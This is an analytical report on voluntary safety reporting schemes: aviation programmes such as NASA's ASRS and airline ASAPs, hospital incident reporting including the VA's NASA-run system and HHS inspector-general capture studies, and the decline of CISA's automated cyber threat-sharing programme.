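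Airline and charter programmes label a report "sole-source" when the FAA has no other evidence of the event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs such a programme for charter and business operators, received 760 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 703 were sole-source. Those reporters were not responding to a case that the FAA had already opened, though some may have feared that one would follow, especially if the aircraft's recorders had captured the event.

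Self-interest matters less if the reports are candid. Reynard found that people admitted human error in more than 70 percent of them. A pilot who files to avoid a suspension has no reason to hide how the mistake happened, since NASA will remove the name and the FAA cannot use the report. The waiver does affect which events people report. Errors that break a rule are probably over-represented, while tiring schedules or badly designed displays that lead to no violation are probably under-represented. NASA accepts that its reports are not a representative sample, so they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

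People also seem to switch reporting schemes according to the protection they offer. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5 percent of the reports in an early analysis and 3 percent in February 2026. Since that analysis, the FAA has given controllers their own programme, with separate terms, and it now runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff, according to Wei and Heim.

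### Reporting inside the airlines

NASA can tell the industry about a hazard but cannot retrain a particular crew, which airlines can do through their own programmes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own company. A committee with one representative each from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews the report and can recommend a remedy such as extra training. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) does not rely on anyone filing a report. Aircraft record their speed, height, engine settings and much else, and the airline's software picks out flights that exceeded a limit, for example by approaching too fast or too steeply.

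| | ASRS | ASAP | FOQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Written accounts | Written accounts | Recorded flight data |
| First recipient | NASA | Employer, union and FAA | Employer |
| Strength | Reaches the whole industry | Can fix a problem at one airline | Measures how often something happens |
| Weakness | Cannot order a remedy | Depends on relations with the employer | Seldom explains why it happened |

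Several ASAPs broke down because they depended on the employer. Pilots at Delta left theirs in 2006. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that programmes at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008, when they came up for their two-yearly renewal. Each lapse came during a dispute between the airline and its pilots. According to Defense Daily, the unions alleged that airlines had used reports to punish the people who wrote them, which the airlines denied. The FAA's leniency did little to reassure a pilot who expected the same report to reach a manager with power over the pilot's job. Because the programmes could not run without the unions' consent, unions could also withhold renewal as leverage in a wider dispute.

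Delta and its pilots agreed in January 2009 to restore a revised programme modelled on that of Northwest, with which Delta had merged. American's programme returned that March. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) called it the last big programme to come back, and the foundation then raised a separate concern that courts could order the release of safety reports. During the lapses, airlines lost warnings and pilots lost a protected way to report to their company, though they could still write to NASA. The same problem recurred on a smaller scale at Comair. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reports that the mechanics' union left the airline's programme after two years because it no longer trusted anyone to run it by the rules.

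Participation can also fade without a dispute. AIN (2025) reports that monthly submissions to the charter programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation that runs it suggested seasonal effects, safer flying or lower participation as possible causes. AIN thought lower participation was more likely because reports to NASA had stayed high. Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports for the whole year, an average of about 1,040 per half-year. The programme received 760 in the first half of 2026, so the decline has continued. The foundation sees the trend as encouraging but is watching for "Reporting Fatigue". Without an independent count of events, it cannot tell which explanation is right.

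Each airline sees only its own flights, so the FAA pools their safety data in Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). *Aviation Data Sharing* (2023), a guide from the insurer Global Aerospace, describes the programme as drawing on hundreds of government and industry sources and removing identifying details. Suppose five airlines each record three ground-proximity warnings a year at the same point on the same approach. Each airline might blame its own crews, but fifteen warnings in one place suggest a fault in the approach, and the written reports may explain how it misleads pilots.

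The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, works to turn such findings into changes. Its members study accidents and pooled data, estimate how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and agree on a list of training, equipment and procedural changes, which companies mostly adopt voluntarily. They then watch the data to see whether the warning signs become rarer, which tests whether the changes worked and not just whether companies adopted them.

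### Has reporting made flying safer?

Flying has become far safer since ASRS began. Crashes of US airliners killed more than 400 people in 1974. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. The safety team estimates that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as its own work.

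The effect of ASRS on safety is difficult to separate from the effects of other changes. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn crews when they are too close to the ground, so a comparison of safety before and after 1976 reflects both the devices and ASRS. Over the following decades, airlines also gained collision-avoidance equipment, more reliable engines, better simulators and training in crew teamwork.

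NASA describes ASRS as key to the development of crew training. It also credits the system with a part in the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation at critical stages of flight and in the early development of collision-avoidance equipment. These claims are plausible but hard to assess, because a report can add to the evidence for a change that would have come anyway. Engineers had worked on collision avoidance since the 1950s, for example, and Congress made the equipment compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California.

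Some airlines lost their ASAPs while others kept them, but fatal accidents are too rare for a comparison between the two groups to show whether the programmes prevent them. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year and averages one fatal accident per ten million flights, and losing its programme for two years doubles the risk. The chance of at least one fatal accident in those two years rises from about 18 to 33 percent. Most airlines in that position would still have none, so a handful of lapses is too few to detect even a doubling of the risk. NASA itself calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

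Evidence about particular hazards is better. The changes at Las Vegas and Los Angeles followed directly from reports, and a dangerous altitude instruction is worth removing even if nobody can count the lives saved. However, NASA chose these examples. According to an archived page of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, between 24 and 36 percent of alerts drew a response each year from 1999 to 2006. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying, and some replies may have promised nothing. Early assessments of the scheme were also mixed. In 1979, its advisory committee called it a proven source of safety benefits but acknowledged that it had not yet caused significant changes in aviation organisations, and FAA regional directors said they had learned nothing useful from it.

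On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presented the NTSB's finding that, before the collision, people had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. Some described helicopters flying above their recommended altitude, as the Army crew was doing that night. One tracking system logged about 66 encounters a month within 1,000 feet, including between five and six within 500 feet.

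Few of the organisations involved knew what the data contained. There was no agreed definition of a close encounter, and early estimates from ASIAS conflicted with later ones. Broderick's *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* reports that one of the FAA's main risk tools had identified no near collisions in Washington airspace among more than 800 incidents over three years. Army systems held no reports of near misses there, and Price also found that controllers feared retaliation for raising safety problems. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators.

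NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists a lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing cause. The board asked the FAA to define "close encounter" and publish a database of such encounters, and asked the Army to find out what keeps its helicopter pilots from reporting. In 1974, the warning had reached only one airline's pilots. By 2025, people had filed reports and computers had logged close encounters, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route away from the runway's approach path.

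## Why do hospitals collect many reports and learn less than hoped?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that hospital accidents killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. It urged hospitals to collect reports from staff, and aviation was the obvious model. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and used interviews with people who ran them to set out what medicine should copy. The successful systems gave reporters as much immunity as was practical and kept their names secret. Independent experts from the same trade analysed the reports and replied quickly. The forms were easy to fill in, and leaders kept supporting the system.

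England chose to collect reports on a large scale. Staff reported to their own hospital, which passed a copy to the National Reporting and Learning System, and by 2013 the system was receiving more than a million reports a year. National reviewers concentrated on severe harm and death. If those made up 0.9 percent of the total, a year's reports contained about 10,000 of them, or 27 a day, which a modest team can read, but the remaining million were too many for anyone to read.

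The United States left the job to private bodies. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can send reports to a Patient Safety Organization, which pools them with other hospitals' reports and sends back its analysis. The law's privilege keeps the material out of court. *Teamwork and Patient Safety in Intensive Care Units* explains that each organisation agrees with its hospitals on what to cover. The health department publishes standard forms, the Common Formats, so that analysts can merge reports from different hospitals, but hospitals may use their own.

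### NASA's system for the veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, copied aviation's incident reporting system almost exactly. In May 2000 it signed an agreement with NASA for a Patient Safety Reporting System (PSRS). According to Nextgov's *Diagnosing errors at VA* (2000), the VA was to pay $8.2 million for a prototype by 2003. NASA began the national rollout in April 2002, and Linda Connell, the director of the aviation system, also ran the PSRS.

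| | Aviation (ASRS) | Veterans' hospitals (PSRS) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | NASA | NASA |
| Reporter's name | NASA returns the strip and keeps no copy | The same |
| Missing details | An analyst calls the reporter | The same |
| What NASA sends out | Alerts, newsletter, studies | Bulletins, newsletter, studies |
| Protection | The FAA won't use the report, and waives penalties for some violations | The VA won't use the report in disciplinary action |
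| Other channels at launch | Few | The VA's own confidential system, begun in 1999 |

A sample report in the slides of *The Patient Safety Reporting System Overview* (Connell, 2002) describes a patient who was due 2 mg of morphine. The pharmacy had run out of 2 mg syringes and sent 4 mg ones with a note to throw half away. The nurse never saw the note and noticed the double dose only at the bedside.

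The VA's internal system soon received far more medical reports than NASA is known to have received. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Confidential Reporting Systems*, a web page archived in January 2009, counts 427,900 safety reports and 14,700 full investigations in the internal system. It describes NASA's system as a "safety valve" for events that staff would not report elsewhere. NASA's *What is the PSRS?* cites 850,000 aviation reports as proof that NASA can keep reports confidential, but gives no figure for medical ones. By December 2020, when the internal system held more than a million entries, the VA's page on confidential reporting described only that system. NASA now offers the PSRS to any medical facility that makes an arrangement with it, and its description no longer mentions the VA. By 2023, the VA shared a reporting system with the military's health agency. The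 NASA system was meant as a proof of concept for all of American medicine, but it did not spread.

The most likely reason is that it offered staff little they could not get elsewhere. A pilot who reports to NASA can avoid a suspension even if the FAA has its own evidence. The VA promised nurses only that it would not use the report itself against them, which did not help if the ward manager already knew about the event. Most pilots in 1976 also had no other safe way to report, while VA staff could take a problem to their hospital's patient safety manager, who had the power to act on it.

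Many also had not heard of the NASA scheme. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at four VA hospitals for *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004). Only 51 percent knew of the scheme, including those who recognised it once an interviewer had explained it. Hospitals could make the local channel attractive at fairly low cost. At one of the four, staff had rarely reported close calls (the VA's term for near misses). After its leaders declared safety a priority and introduced small rewards, staff reported 240 in six months.

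But the VA is only one case, and there is no published count of the reports NASA received. The VA's large internal system may simply have worked well enough.

### How much harm the systems miss

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that US hospitals captured 14 percent of harm events. The inspector general took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened their records, and physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harm events. The inspector general described each event to the hospital and asked whether any of its reporting systems had recorded it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which they had recorded 40.

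Severity made little difference. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. Among those they missed were four deaths from bleeding after blood-thinning drugs. The later study of patients discharged in October 2018 followed much the same method:

| | 2008 patients | 2018 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Recorded by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
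| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

The rise from 14 to 35 percent may mostly reflect hospitals getting better at finding harm, rather than more people reporting it. Fierce Healthcare notes that in the later sample, reviews of medical records picked up 54 percent of the recorded events and live patient monitoring picked up 40 percent. If staff reports were less common than either, they accounted for at most 37 of the 266 events, which is again about 14 percent. The status of another 16 percent of the later events was unclear, so the true rate could be as high as 51 percent.

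Chart reviews in other countries have found similar results. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared one large English hospital's reports with a review of about 1,000 patients' notes. The review found harm in 110 admissions, six of which the reporting system had picked up. Before the national schemes existed, Barach and Small had estimated underreporting at 50 to 96 percent.

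A low capture rate is less worrying than it sounds, because reviewers count all harm from care, including unavoidable harm. In the 2018 sample, the reviewing physicians judged 43 percent of harm events preventable. Patients' notes also leave out most near misses, since a nurse who catches a wrong dose has no reason to record it there. Sari and colleagues found that 7 percent of the incidents they identified appeared only in staff reports. People can also learn a good deal from a small share of events, as they do in aviation, if that share includes the instructive ones, so the two out of 18 is more worrying than the 14 percent.

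### Who reports, and what they leave out

*Interorganisational Patient Safety Incident Reports*, a 2012 study of events that crossed from one care organisation to another, found that nurses had filed 31 of the 40 reports. Registered nurses alone wrote 59 percent, while physicians wrote 20 percent. Some of this gap exists because most hospitals employ more nurses than doctors. Nurses also work at the bedside, where staff noticed 24 of the 40 events during ordinary care. Their routines prompt reports too. For example, a nurse who checks every patient's skin for pressure sores has a form to fill in when one appears.

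Doctors can discuss what went wrong outside the reporting system, at long-established conferences on deaths and complications and in committees that review one another's cases. A surgeon who has already presented a case to colleagues may see little point in describing it again to a risk manager. Barach and Small thought these forums too narrow, because they look for an individual's error and seldom involve other professions. The gap between doctors' and nurses' reporting also varies. In 2021, physicians' share of the near-miss reports in the study of events between organisations reached 34 percent, close to the nurses' 39 percent.

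Fear is one reason staff of all kinds don't report incidents. Barach and Small list the main deterrents as extra work, scepticism, lack of trust and fear of reprisals. In a *blame culture*, staff expect an error to count against whoever made it, whatever the underlying cause. At one of the four VA hospitals GAO studied, distrust kept many clinicians from taking part in reporting, and only five of the 20 interviewed there had a positive view of it. All five had good experiences of the VA's team investigations, which look for flaws in procedures and equipment rather than someone to blame. This suggests that taking part in a fair investigation builds trust, although people with more trust may also be more willing to join one.

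Some hospitals weaken trust in their incident reporting systems by using them for other purposes. According to *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems*, staff now also use these systems to flag colleagues' disruptive behaviour. Doctors who know the system mainly as a way for co-workers to complain about doctors are unlikely to report their own mistakes there.

But the most common reason for silence in the inspector general's studies was that staff did not see the harm as something to report. Hospital administrators thought this was true of 62 percent of the harm events in the 2012 study. Often nobody had made a visible mistake, or the harm was a known side effect, or it was so common that staff had stopped noticing it. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection. Another 25 percent of events were of kinds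 that staff usually did report. If staff had reported all of those, the capture rate would have been 38 percent.

The inspector general interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, none of which kept a list of events that staff had to report. The later study found that definitions still varied so much that harm reportable at one hospital might not be at another. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's disease in 20 percent of missed cases. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that two federal agencies align the definitions, and it lists the recommendation as not yet implemented.

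These habits skew reports towards events that happen at a single moment. A fall has a time, a place and a witness, but a blood clot develops over days and may become apparent after the patient has gone home. Administrators told the inspector general that this could shift money towards preventing falls and away from preventing complex harm that staff are slower to notice.

### What happens to a report

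Even when reports are frank, hospitals have to find patterns across thousands of them. Duke University's health system in North Carolina receives about 1,600 reports a month and sends them to some 9,400 reviewers, mostly managers and safety leaders, according to *Towards the creation of a flexible classification scheme*. If the reviewers shared the work equally, each would see about two reports a year, too few to notice a pattern, so committees have to look for patterns in the pooled data. *Does one size fit all?* tests whether language models can help sort reports, using 47,243 that another American health system gathered in about a year.

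A thorough investigation takes far more time than a manager's quick review. At the VA, five to seven staff from different professions spend up to 45 days working out why an event happened and what to change. The most active of the four hospitals GAO studied completed 20 of these analyses in its best year. If a system the size of Duke's completed 20 a year, it would analyze one in 960 of its reports.

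In the 2012 study, the most common investigation was a short review of a single event, usually by safety staff or a department manager with the people involved. Hospitals left 12 of the 40 recorded events alone because they thought them isolated and unlikely to recur. They may often have been right, but a hospital that sees one such event cannot tell whether it is a one-off or something that happens in a hundred hospitals. National schemes are meant to find that out. Eleven of the 40 reports had also gone into a department's own log, such as a list of infections, and in most of those cases the central safety staff learned of them only from later summaries. For 21 of the 40, the hospital no longer had the full report when the inspector general asked for it.

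Five of the 293 events, or 1.7 percent, led to a new policy or practice. Administrators explained that most of the events did not reveal a flaw in the hospital's procedures, and that some, such as pressure sores, occur even with good procedures. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from events that offer no new lessons.

People who report often never learn whether it mattered. GAO describes a VA intensive care nurse who reached into a drawer for liquid Tylenol and found potassium chloride, which can kill, in a nearly identical container from the same manufacturer. She told her supervisor and the pharmacy, and the hospital stopped stocking the liquid form. She received a cafeteria gift certificate, and a poster warned her colleagues about the two drugs. This went very well by the standards of most hospitals, but she still wondered whether anyone had told the other hospitals, which could have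 had the same two containers.

Her question applies to most hospital reports. Hospitals recorded 94 harm events among the 2018 patients. Official rules required them to report 15 of these to outside bodies, and they reported five. Hospitals also reported seven events voluntarily, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) notes that this count excludes anything sent to Patient Safety Organizations, because the 2005 law protects that information. Hospitals may therefore share more than the count shows, but the law that encourages sharing also keeps outsiders from measuring it.

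Inside the VA, the problem was habit. If an event was not serious enough to require a full investigation, a hospital could fix the cause and move on without reporting it. A 2005 issue of the VA's newsletter *TIPS* told safety managers that when a hospital doesn't enter a report, the others miss the lesson. The morphine near miss shows why managers might not bother to report, since the remedy concerned one pharmacy's practice of sending double-strength syringes. But the Tylenol case looked just as local, and its lesson applied elsewhere.

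Counting reports for the wrong purpose makes things worse, as when English regulators judged hospitals by their reporting rates. Pressure to complete more investigations can also mislead, because a hospital director can meet a target by choosing easy cases. The VA's national centre told the director of one hospital in GAO's study that the hospital had completed too few team investigations, which was probably a fair criticism.

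### Should hospitals collect fewer reports?

Carl Macrae, a researcher who had studied how airlines investigate close calls, drew these complaints together in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016). He argued that healthcare had copied the visible part of aviation's method, collecting reports, but neglected the investigation that makes them useful. Health services urged staff to report everything, then treated the totals as a measure of safety. By his account, a report in an airline starts an investigation, and specialists look for reports that reveal a new or poorly understood risk. On this view, hospitals should aim for fewer reports and put more effort into each.

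The contrast with aviation is slightly overstated, because NASA's aviation scheme also receives far more reports than it can study, though airlines have their own committees and flight-data programmes. Macrae's point about inquiry is therefore stronger than his point about numbers. A hospital with skilled investigators could handle a large number of reports, provided someone sorted them well.

The VA's head of patient safety told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that counting reports was "of very little value" and that the VA's systems existed to find weaknesses it could fix. Defenders of broad reporting argue that nobody can know in advance which report will matter. A national pool can reveal rare hazards, while a local system gives more specific feedback. In the 2012 study, administrators at all 34 hospitals said they relied on staff reports, even though they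 knew how many events went unreported, because someone who was there could describe the circumstances in a way that a search of records could not.

Both sides have evidence. *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems* cites one study that found no link between reporting rates and measures such as mortality, and another in which a hospital's near misses and harm fell after it introduced reporting. Which side is right depends on how easily a scheme can pick out the valuable reports. Asking staff to send only those would require busy nurses to make a judgement that the inspector general found staff made badly.

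England has since moved some way towards Macrae's position. NHS England, which runs the health service, replaced the old database with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. In 2022 it also changed its rules so that hospitals no longer have to investigate every event serious enough to cross a threshold in the same way, and can concentrate on those they expect to learn most from.

### Where reports changed practice

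Better handling of reports encourages people to write them. *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans, Smith and colleagues, 2007) compared ten hospital units in South Australia with ten similar ones. The first group got training, more ways to report, changes in how managers dealt with reports, and more feedback. Reports on its inpatient wards rose by about 60 more per 10,000 days of patient care than on the comparison wards, and nurses wrote 59 of those 60. Doctors in emergency departments reported more, but they supplied only about a quarter of the increase there. The researchers did not assign units at random, and because they made the changes together, the study can't isolate the effect of feedback. It also didn't measure whether patients became safer.

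A quick reply can improve the remedy too. At one VA hospital, the chief surgeon reported two cases in which schedulers had confused patients before surgery. The VA's national centre called him within 24 hours with questions and suggestions. The hospital then formed a small team, including a scheduler who could describe how the confusion arose, which no database would have included. The team found that schedulers identified patients by the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, which two patients could easily share.

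The strongest evidence that reports changed outcomes comes from Serious Hazards of Transfusion, a narrow registry founded in 1996. It collects reports from British hospitals about blood transfusions that went wrong. Its reports linked a rare and sometimes fatal lung injury to plasma from women donors, some of whom develop antibodies during pregnancy that attack the recipient's white blood cells. From late 2003, the English blood service made most of its frozen plasma from men's blood. Chapman and colleagues (2009) found in *Ten years of hemovigilance reports of transfusion-related acute lung injury in the United Kingdom* that probable cases fell from 15.5 per million units of plasma in 1999–2004 to 3.2 in 2005–2006. The later figure rests on two years and very few cases, but coincidence is less likely because the fall came soon after a change aimed at that injury.

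The registry had advantages that a general hospital reporting system lacks. It received few enough reports for specialists to study each one, the reporters and readers worked in the same field, and the harm was distinctive enough to recognise. Most importantly, one blood service could change the plasma for every hospital it supplied without the hospitals having to do anything. Preventing falls, by contrast, requires each ward to change its own routine and keep to it after the people who read the report have moved on.

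## Why did members leave automated cyber threat sharing?

A cyber threat indicator should be easier to act on than a lesson about preventing falls, because a firewall can block a malicious address without anyone changing a routine. The US government built Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) on that idea in 2016 and has offered it free to companies and public agencies ever since. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93 percent.

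Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) exchange the same kind of material as AIS, but through analysts. Their record is also mixed, and comparing the two helps to separate the causes of AIS's decline.

### One malicious address, two routes

An ISAC's members typically pay a yearly fee, and their security staff get access to a portal, mailing lists and chat channels. The centre's analysts compare members' submissions with commercial and government sources, discard stale material and write alerts. Members label what they send with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far it may be shared. Red limits an item to the people in the conversation, amber to recipients' own organisations and clients who need it, and green to the wider community. Items marked clear can be shared with anyone. Members mostly rely on one another to respect these limits.

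Suppose an employee at a bank opens a fake invoice, and the computer starts contacting an unfamiliar server. The bank's security team posts the server's address on the ISAC's portal with a copy of the email and a note on what the malicious program did, and marks the post amber. An analyst finds that two other members reported the same address that week, adds the program's name and sends out an alert that doesn't name the bank. A second bank searches its records and discovers that one of its machines contacted the address the night before. If the attack spreads, the analyst sets up a call where members can ask one another how the email got past their filters and which remedy worked.

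*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, explains that AIS replaces the analyst with software at almost every step. The bank's software converts the address into a standard machine-readable format and sends it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that runs the scheme. An automated check looks for personal information and refers anything doubtful to an analyst. CISA withholds the bank's name and releases the address into one or more of three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies that have signed a closer agreement. Other participants' software collects the address and, if its settings allow, blocks it. All this can happen before a person has read anything. But the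 second bank may receive only the address, without any mention of the invoice or whether the attacker still uses the server.

### When the numbers fell

DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) has the longest run of figures. Its count of indicators includes defensive measures, such as rules for detecting an attack.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared (millions) |
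|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.73 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.41 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.58 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.04 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.89 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.81 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.05 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.28 |

Half the participants left in 2021, but the flow of indicators dropped by only 18 percent that year. The flow collapsed in 2022, when few participants left.

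One federal agency accounts for nearly all of that collapse. It stopped sharing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, which covers the inspector general's 2024 audit. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal collection fell from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, a drop of 9.07 million. The drop across all three collections was 9.08 million. By subtraction, the other two together went from about 404,000 to about 396,000. Companies have no access to the federal collection, so they lost almost nothing when the agency stopped sharing.

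The recovery in 2024 was just as narrow, coming mostly from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on its customers' indicators. These made up 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total of 10.28 million probably counts the same ones twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.05 million in 2023.

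The 2020 peak is uncertain as well. In the 2022 audit, DHS OIG could not trace the reported counts for 2019 and 2020 back to their sources because CISA's documents were incomplete and contradicted one another. CISA staff had lost direct access to the figures in 2018, when a shortage of people ended the dashboard that produced them. The 93 percent fall is measured from the unverified 2020 count.

### Why participants left

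The loss of participants is harder to explain than the loss of indicators. Several changes came close together:

| Change | Date | Could it explain the lost participants? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA lost two contractor posts that supported AIS | August 2021 | Perhaps some of the halving in 2021 |
| CISA launched a new version of the system | March 2022 | Not the halving, which came earlier |
| CISA paused its efforts to recruit participants | May 2022 | Not the halving, but perhaps the lack of replacements |
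| The federal agency stopped sharing | 2022 | No, it was one participant |
| CISA switched off the old version | May 2023 | Perhaps the fall from 135 to 88, if some participants never moved to the new one |

The inspector general attributed the overall decline largely to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. That may be right, but half of the participants had already left before the pause in outreach that the 2024 audit criticised. The loss of two contractors also seems too small to explain why 154 organisations left in a year.

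Some members that left may still receive the data. The table counts only direct connections, so an organisation counts as a loss even if it now gets AIS indicators through an ISAC, a commercial product or a service that federal agencies share. One Treasury security centre, for example, opted out of AIS and took CISA's indicators from a commercial aggregator instead, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

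Participants also had long-standing complaints about the indicators they received. For DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), auditors asked 17 participants about them. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do, and six had to add information from other sources. Five found the scheme effective or helpful. Some organisations could not tell whether they needed to act on an indicator or whether it was only for information. Only two of the 188 participants had shared an indicator themselves in 2017.

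Eight organisations said much the same in the 2022 audit and also complained about false positives, which are warnings about harmless things. Some of the addresses in the public collection belonged to legitimate services, and CISA had to improve the list that keeps these out. Even when a scheme is free, false positives take up analysts' time. If a feed sets off 20 alerts a day and an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each one, the checks take five hours, most of a working day. If only one alert is real, four and three-quarter hours go to checking false positives.

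The new version of AIS lets CISA attach a score to an indicator showing whether other sources support it, so that participants can filter out weak ones. By the 2025 audit, participants were less worried about the quantity of data than about sorting it. AIS has no collections for particular sectors, and some organisations prefer smaller feeds that cover only their own sector.

Poor quality alone does not explain the timing, because participants were already complaining about it in 2017 and the scheme kept growing for another three years. Poor quality may, however, have made participants more willing to leave AIS once staying connected took some effort. The 2015 law that shields companies from liability for sharing can't explain the change either, because it was in force in every year in the table. In November 2026, industry associations were asking Congress to renew the law for ten more years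 (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

Evidence from participants is thin. For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG asked 135 organisations for their views, and ten replied, all private. The non-federal participants it interviewed found AIS useful, but people who still value a scheme are more likely to answer questions about it. CISA was spending about $1 million a month on AIS, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant, though some of these pass the data on to many customers. It had not decided whether to keep AIS in the long term, but told the auditors that it had no immediate plan to close it and would finish weighing the costs and benefits by June 2026. That October, CISA published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure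 threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Is shared threat data worth having?

A poor feed is a reason to leave only if a better one exists, and researchers have found problems with paid feeds too. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints. Most overlapped little, and larger feeds were not reliably better. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading commercial vendors. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, only 2.5 to 4 percent of the indicators overlapped on average. When both vendors listed an indicator, one had it about a month later than the other.

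Because vendors' data overlaps so little, each vendor adds something, but a customer who buys from one probably misses most of what is known about an attacker. Pooled feeds can have the opposite problem, since a scheme that gathers data from other schemes can grow very large without giving its members much new information. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that runs the ISAC for state and local governments, reviewed its own sources in 2024. *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that federal sources supplied more than 35 percent of the data, but on average less than 2 percent of that was both unique and shareable. The centre had just lost its federal funding and had reason to play down the loss, but it plausibly explains that most of what CISA sent to state and local governments had originally come from the centre. The volunteer coalition that Bouwman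 and colleagues studied in 2022 also mostly collected what industry sources already had.

Government feeds can also arrive late. Treasury's security centre told auditors that information from CISA reached it weeks or months after the attackers had been active. By then, a defender can do little more than search old records for signs of a break-in.

The 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed in 2020 wanted to save their analysts' time, so they preferred a small number of well-explained indicators that suited their organisation and did not much mind low coverage. AIS supplied nearly the opposite. Public sources are no closer to what these buyers wanted, since hardly any of the indicators that Jin and colleagues collected in 2024 came with a detection rule.

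The earlier studies compared lists, so they could not show whether anyone acted on them. The tracing experiment by Galloway and colleagues came closer to measuring use. Its results give some support to automatic sharing, because the data was valuable once it reached someone who could act on it. However, the experiment used new samples, and much of the data that circulates is not new.

### Centres that depend on members or on a funder

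FS-ISAC, the financial sector's sharing centre, has operated since 1999 and has several thousand member firms. It is funded mainly by fees that rise with a firm's size. Banks face many of the same criminals and gain little when a rival suffers fraud, so they have a strong interest in one another's warnings. US bank supervisors also recommended in 2014 that the institutions they oversee join. FS-ISAC's survival therefore doesn't prove that fees or good analysis keep members, and its steady membership doesn't show how many contribute.

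The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, and it was free to them until it began charging fees in June 2025. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reports that federal money had supported it since 2005. CISA announced a $10 million cut in March 2025, and Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports that the emergency money that followed ran out in September. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the yearly price for the smallest governments, those with budgets under $25 million, would rise by $500 to $1,495.

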